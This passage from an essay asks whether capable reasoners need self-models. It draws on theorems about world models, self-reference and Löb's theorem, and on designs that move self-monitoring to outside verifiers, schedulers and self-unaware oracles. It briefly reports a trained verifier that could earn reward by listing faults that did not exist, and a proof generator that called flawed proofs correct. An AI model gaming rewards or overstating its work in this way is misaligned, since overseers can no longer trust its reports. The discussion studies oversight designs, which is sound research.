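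Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that can't see the full state of their environment. The extension holds because the goals still refer to the true state and have no time limit, so after the first choice the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. A robot that couldn't see whether the door had opened would still have to bet correctly on how often it would open, and, as Cifuentes points out, it might achieve its goal without knowing that it had. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing how its world works.

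*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that hidden states can also force an agent to have a memory, even if the agent only has to do well on average. Suppose a robot returns to a closed door that it may have locked earlier. The door has a 10% chance of opening if the robot locked it and a 90% chance if it didn't. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it will make the same bet about whether the door will open, and be right only half the time, averaged over the two cases. If its memory distinguished the two cases, it could be right 90% of the time.

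### Do these theorems reach the self?

None of these theorems is specifically about a self, so applying them to self-models requires an inference. Suppose a warehouse robot's goals depend on its battery. The charge is then part of the environment's state, and an observer could offer the robot bets on how often a trip will leave the battery less than half full. A robot that did well on enough goals of this kind would have to encode how fast its battery drains. The same reasoning applies to its grip, its wheels and any limits on its memory that affect its success.

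*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) comes close to a working example. It proves that agents that learn the values of actions, as in Q-learning, also encode a world model if they train on enough different rewards. In one test case, an agent controlled a simulated robot arm called Reacher and trained only to reach positions. The researchers extracted a model of the arm's movement from this agent and used it to train new policies for goals about speed. These policies were close to optimal. The arm is the agent's body, so the agent had an accurate self-model in the broad sense.

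But nothing in the theorems marks the arm or the battery as "me". If two robots share the warehouse and the goals involve both batteries, the model has to cover both. Only one battery drains when the agent chooses to lift a box, but that isn't enough to show that the battery is the agent's own. A crane that the robot operates by remote control also responds to its choices, and it isn't part of the robot.

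Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that don't affect whether it achieves its goals. Such a theorem could show that an agent needs a self-concept only if the agent had a goal that depended on one, such as avoiding the first robbery after reading a warning about program X.

The assumptions also rule out cases like the anvil, where an agent destroys its own hardware. Richens and colleagues assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, which means no damage is permanent, and they place the agent's policy outside the environment, as Hutter does with AIXI. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the situations in which an agent loses most by leaving itself out of its world model.

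The theorem also doesn't show that an agent needs to predict its own behavior. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. It has to compare its chances of success with each option, which looks like a forecast about itself. But a nearly optimal robot makes few mistakes later, so it can get the forecast almost right by assuming it will make the best choices. A robot that often botched repairs would benefit from knowing that it did, but it might not be good enough for the theorem to apply.

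### Bennett's three selves

Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, tries to prove directly that certain abilities require a self. In one theorem, Bennett concludes that if an agent can gain by treating events it caused differently from events it observed, its internal state must record which events it caused. For example, a robot that sees a barometer needle fall should expect rain, but not if it moved the needle itself. If it remembers only that the needle fell, it will act the same way in both cases.

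This is close to true by definition. Bennett assumes that the agent's actions depend on its internal state, so the agent can act differently in two cases only if its state differs between them. By the same argument, an agent that gains by treating red and green lights differently must encode their colour. An agent that misses the opportunity to gain doesn't need the record.

This theorem yields a very simple self. One bit is enough, and the robot could set it by checking whether its motor was running when the needle moved. Bennett's "first-order self" is the least specific feature that is present in every event the agent caused and absent from every event it merely observed, and a running motor might qualify. AIXI can already tell the two kinds of event apart because it records its actions separately from its observations, but it might still drop an anvil on its own computer.

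Bennett's further theorems involve a second player. A second-order self is roughly the agent's representation of how someone else represents it, and a third-order self adds another such layer. In the communication theorem, a speaker must send one of two messages without knowing whether the listener reverses every signal. The speaker succeeds at most half the time without a test signal, but can always succeed if it can send one and react to the response. In Bennett's simulations, which used more signals, two well-chosen tests raised the success rate from 18.5% to 92.6%.

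These results show that the speaker needs information about the listener. Bennett holds that reacting to the response requires a second-order self. But a modem that tests whether a line inverts its signals could solve the same problem with one stored bit, without representing how anyone sees it.

The commitment theorem concerns a player that could exploit the other player's trust. If it can't give up that option, the other player never trusts it. If it can give up the option without losing too much, there is an equilibrium in which it does so and the other player trusts it. In the simulations, free promises produced no trust, while binding commitments produced trust 44% of the time over one round and 95% over five. When Bennett added players who were known to be either honest or sometimes dishonest, promises alone produced trust 63% of the time over one round.

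Bennett holds that making a binding commitment requires a third-order self. But a program that always paid to give up the option would reach the same equilibrium without representing the other player. The theorem supports the value of commitment more than the need for a self. Neither this theorem nor the one about communication applies to a theorem prover that works alone.

### Rewriting every part of oneself

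*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a much rarer ability does require a detailed self-model. If a finite system can deliberately modify every part of itself and gets no description of itself from outside, it must store a self-description. Rewards from outside don't remove this need, because they can help the system select which changes to keep but don't give it the access to itself that it needs to make them.

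Most reasoners don't need this ability. AlphaZero, for example, never had to rewrite its own training procedure. Giving a system its own source code would also violate the assumption that it gets no description of itself from outside.

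## Can any reasoner have a complete model of itself?

A complete self-description would seem to need a description of the description, and so on without end. But there is a way round this, and it works even in English:

> Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction. The reader uses the part in quotation marks twice, first as plain text and then as a quotation, so that part doesn't need to contain a description of itself.

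The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938, now known as the recursion theorem. For any task that a program can perform on the text of a program, such as printing it or measuring its length, Kleene showed that some program performs that task on its own text. The statement and proof took up two lines of a short paper, according to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010).

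*Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) explains how to build such a program for any task A. The construction starts with a helper program F, which takes the text of any program M and writes a new program that runs M on M's own text, then does A with the result. When F is given its own text, it writes a program R that first runs F on F's text. That is the same calculation that produced R, so its result is R's text, and R then does A with it.

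Fenner also asks students to write a program that reads a file and prints "That's me!" only if the file contains the program's own code. A delivery robot could use the same method to check whether a warning about program X applies to it. But a program can't learn everything about itself from its code alone. Two computers running the same code would both print "That's me!", and neither could work out from the code which computer it was.

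A program also can't keep a full record of its own changing memory. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. If a program has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 100 of them to describe the other 900, those 100 bits can distinguish only a tiny fraction of the states the 900 could be in.

### What a program can't learn from its own code

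More serious difficulties arise when a program uses its description of itself to predict what it will do. If it runs a copy of itself to find out, the copy will also run a copy, and so on, and the program will never reach a decision.

No method, however clever, lets a reasoner correctly predict its own answers in every case. Any reasoner asked "Will you answer no to this question?" is wrong if it answers yes, because it hasn't answered no. It is also wrong if it answers no, because it has then given the answer it said it wouldn't give. It can avoid a mistake only by giving neither answer.

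The same problem arises with actions. Suppose a predictor takes the text of any program and reports whether that program will press a left or a right button. A program called Contrary gets its own text by Kleene's method, gives it to the predictor, and presses the button that the predictor didn't name. The predictor therefore either is wrong about Contrary or never answers. Someone could write a Contrary for any predictor, including one that an agent uses to forecast its own choices, so no predictor is right about every program.

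In the 1930s, Alan Turing used an argument of this kind to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Any program that tries to predict this will fail on a program that stops if it is predicted to run forever and otherwise runs forever.

An outsider who sees the predictor report "left" can still be sure that Contrary will press right. But nobody can give Contrary a correct prediction that it will then use to choose. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

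Philosophers have applied this idea to people. Takács reports that in 1950 Karl Popper drew on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof to argue that self-prediction is impossible. Donald MacKay later imagined a scientist who studies your brain and correctly predicts what you will do, such as order soup. If you heard the prediction and believed it, your brain would no longer be in the state the scientist had studied, so the prediction might no longer hold. MacKay concluded that you have no obligation to accept the prediction until you have made up your mind. But the prediction might still hold after you hear it if, for example, you love soup and would order it either way.

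Takács concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself, but this follows only if determinism includes the claim that someone inside the world could predict everything in it. The argument still works if Contrary is completely deterministic, with every step following from its code and the predictor's.

A program can also make only limited use of its own code to improve itself. Fenner proves that no program can find the shortest equivalent of every program. If one could, a program R could use it to list programs that have no shorter equivalent until it found one longer than R, and then do whatever that program does. R would then be a shorter equivalent of a program that was supposed to have none. An agent can still find ways to shorten its code, but it has no general method for finding the shortest version.

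### When deciding is the fastest way to find out

Turing's argument allows programs to run forever, but real decisions have deadlines. If an offer expires on Friday, not accepting it by then amounts to turning it down. With a deadline, prediction is always possible in principle, because a predictor can run the decider until time is up and treat the lack of an answer as a no. But Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, shows that a general predictor must sometimes take longer than the decider.

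Imagine a table of every decider that answers yes or no within a time limit. The first three rows might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Decider 3 | No | No | Yes |
| New decider | No | Yes | No |

The new decider answers question 1 with the opposite of Decider 1's answer, question 2 with the opposite of Decider 2's, and so on. If a predictor could work out any answer in the table within the time limit, the new decider could use it and also finish in time, since reversing an answer takes almost no time. The new decider would then have a row in the table. But it disagrees with every row at least once, so no such predictor exists.

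The same argument applies to a decider predicting its own decisions. Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself making a decision is less efficient than just making it. He thinks this explains why people feel free, since they generally can't know what they will decide until they have worked through the decision.

But the theorem only rules out a fast method that works for every decision, and many decisions are easy to foresee. For years, Lloyd and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order because she could remember his earlier lunches, so she didn't have to simulate his deliberation. He could have predicted his order the same way.

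Lloyd's paper ends with a self-administered test for whether you are likely to believe you have free will. Anyone who can reason about their own behaviour and claims to predict their own decisions counts as a liar on this test. That is too harsh unless they claim to predict all their decisions. Lloyd notes that better methods can make prediction errors rarer and rarer, though no method can eliminate them. A reasoner can usually plan its day or divide its effort despite some errors.

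### Why a reasoner can't prove that its proofs are reliable

A reasoner may also be unable to prove that its own conclusions are true without contradicting itself. Suppose it accepts only what it can prove from a fixed set of axioms, which are strong enough for it to reason about programs. If it can prove that everything it can prove is true, it can also prove a contradiction.

A program from Fenner's notes, which I'll call Searcher, shows why. Searcher goes through every possible proof and stops if it finds a proof that Searcher runs forever. The reasoner knows how Searcher works, so it knows that such a proof would make Searcher stop. If the reasoner also trusts its proofs, it must accept that such a proof would mean Searcher runs forever. Searcher can't do both, so the reasoner concludes that no such proof exists, and therefore that Searcher runs forever.

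But the reasoner has just proved that Searcher runs forever. Searcher will eventually find this proof and stop, and the reasoner can prove that too by following Searcher's steps. The reasoner can therefore prove both that Searcher stops and that it runs forever.

Without the assumption of trust, Searcher gives a version of Gödel's 1931 result. If the reasoner never proves anything false, Searcher runs forever, but the reasoner can't prove this.

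Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. According to Löb's theorem, if a reasoner of this kind can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can prove P. If it could prove that all its possible proofs were correct, it could therefore prove any statement, including that 0 = 1.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can lead an agent to choose wrongly even when the choice is easy. An agent that knows its own code can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would leave it better off, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

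If the agent could prove P, it would take the $5 and not the $10. The first half of P would then be false, which makes P true, because logic counts an if-then statement as true when its first half is false. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that if it can prove P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

More thinking doesn't help this agent. It would have done better knowing less about its own code, because an agent that treated both options as open would take the $10.

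An agent that designs a successor faces a similar obstacle. If the successor uses the same axioms, the agent can't prove that everything the successor proves will be true. It may be able to prove this for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

These limits don't prevent a reasoner from proving difficult theorems. Lean could check the proof of the local smoothing conjecture without first proving that Lean was reliable. Mathematicians are also confident in their proofs without having proved that they never make mistakes.

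### Letting the predictor toss a coin

Contrary defeats any predictor that has to give a definite answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an imaginary device that avoids the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. A program can ask this reflective oracle whether the probability that a given program will output 1 is "at least *p*" or "at most *p*", for some number *p*. The program it asks about can use the same oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, both answers are true, and the oracle may choose between them at random.

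Suppose Contrary asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is at least or at most one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is "at least" and 1 if the answer is "at most".

| If Contrary's probability of outputting 1 is | The oracle must answer | Contrary's probability of outputting 1 would then be |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | "At least" every time | 0 |
| Below 0.5 | "At most" every time | 1 |
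| Exactly 0.5 | Either, so it can give each answer half the time | 0.5 |

The only stable probability is one half. If Contrary asked about 0.8 instead, the oracle would have to answer "at least" 20% of the time, and Contrary would output 1 the other 80% of the time. The oracle's answers about Contrary are always true, but they are about a probability, so the oracle never has to predict what Contrary will do on a particular occasion.

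A reflective oracle also helps when two players try to predict each other. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player ran the other's code to predict its choice, both would keep simulating each other forever. With a reflective oracle, each chooses heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use the oracle to predict each other always reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

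No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does. Wyeth and Hutter note that a program can approximate one by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. But researchers who have designed agents around these oracles still assume that the agents have unlimited computing power.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

An agent that has its own code and knows its inputs may still be unsure what it will do, because it hasn't worked out the answer. Standard probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

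*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to such facts and revises them each day. The probabilities act as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 30% is a price of 30 cents. The program sets its prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If it kept giving 30% to a recognisable kind of statement that always turned out to be true, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying those shares. The program therefore has to learn the pattern, often long before it can prove the individual statements.

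The program also learns what its own probabilities are, within a margin that shrinks over time. It can handle a sentence that behaves like Contrary, such as "On day 1,000, the program will give this sentence a probability below 80%." If the price that day were 70 cents, the sentence would be true and each share would be worth $1, so traders would want to buy. If the price were 90 cents, the shares would be worthless, so traders would want to sell. As the program meets more such sentences, its price for them gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 it is on.

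Eventually, the program's beliefs about its future beliefs also become reasonable. Its current probability for a statement comes to match the average probability it expects to give that statement later. For example, if it expected its probability to rise from 30% to 60%, it would already have raised it. If it learned that it would later be more than 95% sure of a statement, it would generally become at least 95% sure now.

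*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account, presents this as a substitute for the kind of trust that leads to contradiction. The program trusts that its later judgement is probably right, without a proof that it is. Even this trust has to allow for paradoxical sentences. If the program learned that it would give the sentence about day 1,000 a probability of exactly 80%, it would know the sentence was false, so it should not adopt the 80% figure. The guarantee therefore applies only when the program's information about its later probabilities is slightly imprecise.

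These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the program may be badly wrong about itself for a very long time before then. It also uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method impractical. Their result shows that a program can have increasingly accurate beliefs about itself without running into paradox, but not that an efficient reasoner needs such beliefs.

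### Rough self-models

Everyday self-models are much simpler than complete ones, but they can still be accurate. One example is a record showing that a prover fails on three in ten theorems. Demski and Garrabrant argue that any agent smaller than its world needs high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs instead of every atom. An agent can describe itself in the same way.

A forecast can also affect what it predicts without causing a paradox. Suppose a theorem prover works harder when it forecasts a lower chance of success, so that its real chance is 90% minus half its forecast. If it forecasts 80%, its real chance is only 50%, but if it forecasts 60%, its real chance is also 60%. Whenever the real chance changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast is correct. Contrary has no such forecast when the predictor must name a button, because Contrary always presses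 the other one.

A system that does very little can have a complete self-model. For example, a program that prints "I print this sentence" and then stops has correctly described everything it does. But a reasoner that can understand questions about its own answers can't answer all of them correctly, however much computing power it has, so its self-model can't be complete. High capability therefore can't depend on a complete self-model, though it could still depend on a partial one.

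## Can self-monitoring be moved out of the solver?

A reasoner might depend on a partial self-model outside its solver, the part that produces answers. Designers can give the solver as little information about itself as possible and have other programs or people check its work and set its time limits.

### Byrnes's oracle

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed an extreme version of this in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). His machine would learn as language models do, by predicting hidden parts of a huge body of data. It could learn a great deal about computers, but its world model would represent its own computer no differently from any other.

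Such a machine couldn't treat a question as addressed to it, so Byrnes would use simple outside code to query its world model. The code might search for the "least improbable scenario" in which somebody cures cancer within ten years. If the scenario described a scientist combining two therapies, people could try the combination. The code would save the answer to disk, and the world model would contain no record of this.

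Byrnes claimed that this design could compete with any other. He thought it was incompatible with reinforcement learning, which gives a system a special concept of its own actions, but he expected prediction alone to achieve a great deal. The machine could even help improve itself if engineers described it in the third person and asked it how scientists might make that type of machine better.

He soon corrected one of his examples, an unlimited computer that searches for the simplest program that predicts everything on the internet. He had written that the resulting world model would not contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer". After a reader objected, he added that the search only chooses a program, and that it isn't obvious whether the chosen program would have a concept of itself. Similarly, a training procedure with no self-concept can still produce a language model that has one.

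The reader mainly objected that nobody knows how to build a world model that reliably lacks a self-concept, or how to tell in advance whether a system will have one. He also pointed out that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it. Another reader doubted that designers could remove every trace of the machine from its data. An advertising company he had worked for stripped out personal details to the legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow each customer down to about three people. Byrnes replied that he would leave the data alone and block the machine's access to facts about its current processing, such as "I wrote '0' into register X".

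About two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes called the restriction "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle. He also thought it would probably make the world model worse, because it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), he wrote that he had come to think prediction alone probably wouldn't produce general intelligence, and that he regretted using the term "self-awareness". His real concern was whether a machine ever performs a calculation because of the effects the calculation will have outside the algorithm. A predictor could learn to predict its own internal activity, as one more stream of data, without trying to influence it.

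### When a forecast changes the facts

An example in Byrnes's 2021 essay supports the reader's point about prediction. People secretly read a machine's forecasts for a stock and buy whenever they predict a rise. If nobody buys, the price is equally likely to rise or fall, but buying raises the chance of a rise to 80%. The machine's forecasts of a rise are therefore right 80% of the time and its forecasts of a fall 50%, so it learns to forecast only rises. Its forecasts are fairly accurate, but its world model is wrong about why the price goes up. One of Byrnes's remedies is to tell the machine what people learned from its forecasts.

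Other researchers have tried to handle the problem by changing how the question is worded. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats language models as predictors of the world and proposes choosing carefully what a question asks them to assume. The plan for the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives each question to a fresh copy of the system with no memory of earlier questions. The question either leaves the AI out or stipulates that the AI's answer has no effect on the world.

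A newer version of the plan lets the predictor forecast the effects of its own published answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this needn't lead it to prefer some effects over others, because it learns only from a fixed dataset and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers.

Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of failing if a machine publishes a forecast above 50%, and a 5% chance otherwise. Outside code can query the predictor for what would follow each possible forecast. Both 90% and 5% would be correct if published, so the code has to choose between them by a rule that people have written and can inspect. The predictor only has to work out what would happen if a certain machine published a certain number. The surrounding code, rather than a self-concept in the predictor, can supply the fact that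 this machine is the one answering.

This is still only a design. Bengio and colleagues state what preparing the training data must achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm for it. They also accept that a network could have beliefs it can't express in words, so its designers might not find a self-concept if one developed.

### A checker that knows nothing about the solver

Solvers with outside checks are already common, unlike self-unaware oracles. The clearest example is Lean, in which a small program called the kernel checks each proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example that proves b = a from the assumption that a = b. The proof applies a symmetry rule to the assumption, and the kernel accepts it because the result is exactly the statement to be proved.

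The kernel has no information about who wrote a proof or how often that author is wrong, so it gives an overconfident solver and a well-calibrated one the same verdict on the same proof. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes the proof as a Lean file, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. Nobody could check a file that long by reading it, but because the kernel can check it, nobody has to rely on Claude's confidence in the proof.

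As *AIProver* (2026) explains, Lean can certify that a formal proof is valid, but a separate judge must decide whether the formal theorem means the same as the original. If a careless translation turns "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" into "some even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", Lean will accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a proof.

Errors in translation are common. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that translates theorems into Lean, using 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Nearly all its translations passed Lean's checks, but only about 57% to 62% preserved the original meaning. Most questions outside mathematics and software, such as why a bridge collapsed or whether a drug is worth testing, can't be translated at all.

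### Training a verifier, then putting it back

Where no exact checker exists, developers can train a model to check solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for proofs in ordinary language, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The team then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score.

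The verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing faults that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed faults were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on that judgement too. The second model's average rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. The generator could use the verifier's criticism to improve a proof, but when asked to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

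DeepSeek responded by training self-assessment into the generator. It now had to follow each proof with its own list of faults and a score, and its reward became:

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The accuracy term is 1 minus the gap between the two scores, multiplied by a rating of the criticism. In the table, the criticism is assumed to get full marks whenever the scores agree.

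| Verifier's view of the proof | Generator's view | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Minor gaps | Minor gaps | 0.62 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

Training rewards the generator for admitting a fault in its proof, and much more for fixing the fault before submitting. After this training, the generator made 32 separate attempts at each of 31 olympiad-level problems and could revise its proofs. The proofs it rated highest scored well above the average attempt, so it had learned to tell its better proofs from its worse ones. However, the scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier, so this test would miss any errors that both the generator and the verifier overlook.

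For the hardest contests, a single final model both wrote and checked the proofs. It began with 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times. In every later round it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the criticisms, and wrote a new proof for each of the 512 pairs. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

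The checks need no self-concept, even though the same network wrote the proofs. For each check, the model gets a problem, a proof and the marking rules, and the task would be the same if the proof came from another source. These results also don't show that the generator had to get good at evaluating itself, because Shao and colleagues could have run a similar search with a separate verifier.

An outside loop can help even without special training. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) cites a system that put existing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, through rounds of checking and revision. The system also solved five of the six olympiad problems, far more than the models solved without the loop.

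### A manager that does no mathematics

Designers can move planning out of the solver as well as checking. In Danus, a system that Liu helped to build, a scheduling agent decides which approach to try next and when to give up. It assigns small problems to between three and nine workers but does no mathematics itself. A fresh copy of the verifier judges each claim that a worker submits. The software prevents the scheduler from adding claims to the list of verified facts and workers from approving their own.

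Information about how the work is going is therefore mostly in the manager's plans and in shared files that list failed approaches. A worker has its own task, a summary of the shared notes, and any facts it looks up.

Liu describes a problem about matroids, a kind of combinatorial structure, on which GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress. Three runs of Rethlas, a simpler loop with one author and one verifier, also failed to produce a proof that the verifier accepted. Danus solved the problem in about five days, with GPT-5.5 doing most of the work. Danus accumulated 3,157 verified facts, and the final proof used 499 of them. It also used far more computing than a single model would, so the division of labour may not fully explain its success.

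A proof assembled in this way needs a very reliable verifier. If each accepted fact had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 499 were right would be only 0.7%. For that chance to reach 90%, no more than about one in 4,700 accepted facts could be false. Liu reports that Danus's verifier occasionally accepts false claims. When somebody finds one, the system can delete it along with everything that depends on it.

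Liu's group later built Pharos for stronger models. Its workers spend one or two hours on each fact, compared with about ten minutes in Danus, so outside checks come less often. A worker presumably has to catch more of its own mistakes between checks. Stronger solvers may therefore do more self-monitoring because it is convenient, even when designers could have kept it outside the solver.

### Reading the solver from outside

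A probe, a small program trained to estimate confidence from a model's internal activity, moves self-monitoring only partly out of the solver. The probe stores which patterns of activity tend to accompany wrong answers, but the patterns are in the solver. If nothing in the solver's activity distinguished right answers from wrong ones, a probe wouldn't work. A verifier that reads only the finished answer doesn't depend on the solver's activity differing in this way.

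When the probe's reading is low, other software can request another attempt or send the answer to a person, so the solver doesn't need to receive the reading. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes something similar for the Scientist AI, with separate statistical methods estimating how far off the network's probabilities might be. A user given a 3% estimate and a warning that the true figure might be 10% could plan for 10%, even if the network had no information about its own errors.

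### Shared blind spots

Repeated checks help only if they don't all miss the same errors. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of spotting the flaw in a bad proof. If 64 checks are independent, a flawed proof has about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. But if the verifier can't recognise the flaw in 5% of bad proofs, at least that 5% will pass, however many checks it runs. More search didn't fix KataGo's problem with rings for the same reason.

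A fresh copy of the solver may be less attached to the solver's earlier reasoning. Rethlas gives its author a continuous record of past attempts but starts its verifier afresh each time, so that the author's reasoning doesn't distract it. A fresh copy still can't supply knowledge that the solver lacks.

Some apparent blind spots come from how the checking is organised. Liu reports that three leading systems, including Claude Fable 5.1, reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a program in which one agent proposes errors and another decides which are real, then found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a further test with GPT-6 Astra, OSVerify examined 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's own model had missed. Liu selected these cases to illustrate what the systems can do, so they don't show how often OSVerify misses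 errors.

The second agent is there because strict checking also rejects some correct proofs. If each of 64 independent checks wrongly rejects a correct proof 1% of the time, about 47% of correct proofs will fail at least one check.

### What comes back to the solver

A solver that receives its verifier's comments gets evidence about itself. If its last five proofs failed at the same kind of step, it could infer that it is bad at such steps. *a case for llms as self predictors*, an online essay, argues that a language model's outputs and their consequences form a loop with its environment, and that the model comes to predict itself as part of that loop. The Scientist AI plan avoids this kind of feedback because feeding the system's answers and new observations into its next question could turn it into an agent.

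Designers can limit what the feedback reveals about the solver. The comment "Lemma 3 is false when n = 2" gives a solver what it needs to repair the proof without mentioning who wrote it. Models can act on such a comment when the work appears to be someone else's, and in the relabelling experiment they often flagged more errors when it did. The solver's success rate is mainly useful for deciding how long to keep trying, and the scheduler can decide that instead. Keeping the solver from learning about itself is easier with a prover that has seen only formal mathematics than with a language model, which could guess from the comments that it is an AI whose work somebody is checking.

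### Does the whole system have a self-model?

Suppose a prover has no confidence signal but works alongside a verifier and a scheduler. The scheduler's files show that one approach has failed four times and that proofs of this type usually take two hours. The prover alone has no self-model, but the system made up of all three programs does, because the verifier's scores and the failure count are forms of self-monitoring and the two-hour estimate supports self-prediction.

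Either boundary works, but people should use the same one to measure ability and to look for a self-model. It would be misleading to credit the prover with a theorem it found only because the scheduler stopped it from repeating a failed approach, and then use the prover to show that strong reasoning needs no self-monitoring. Lean is a less clear case because it is a general tool that many solvers share, and it keeps no record of any of them. But once a program stores Lean's results and uses them to choose the prover's next attempt, they are information about how the system's own work is going.

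Even the whole system may have no self-concept. Danus's manager has to track which worker is stuck, but it doesn't need to represent the workers and itself as parts of one system. For the bank forecast, however, some part of the system has to connect the number it is about to publish with the number that depositors will read. A programmer can make that connection in advance with a line of code if she knows where the forecasts will go.
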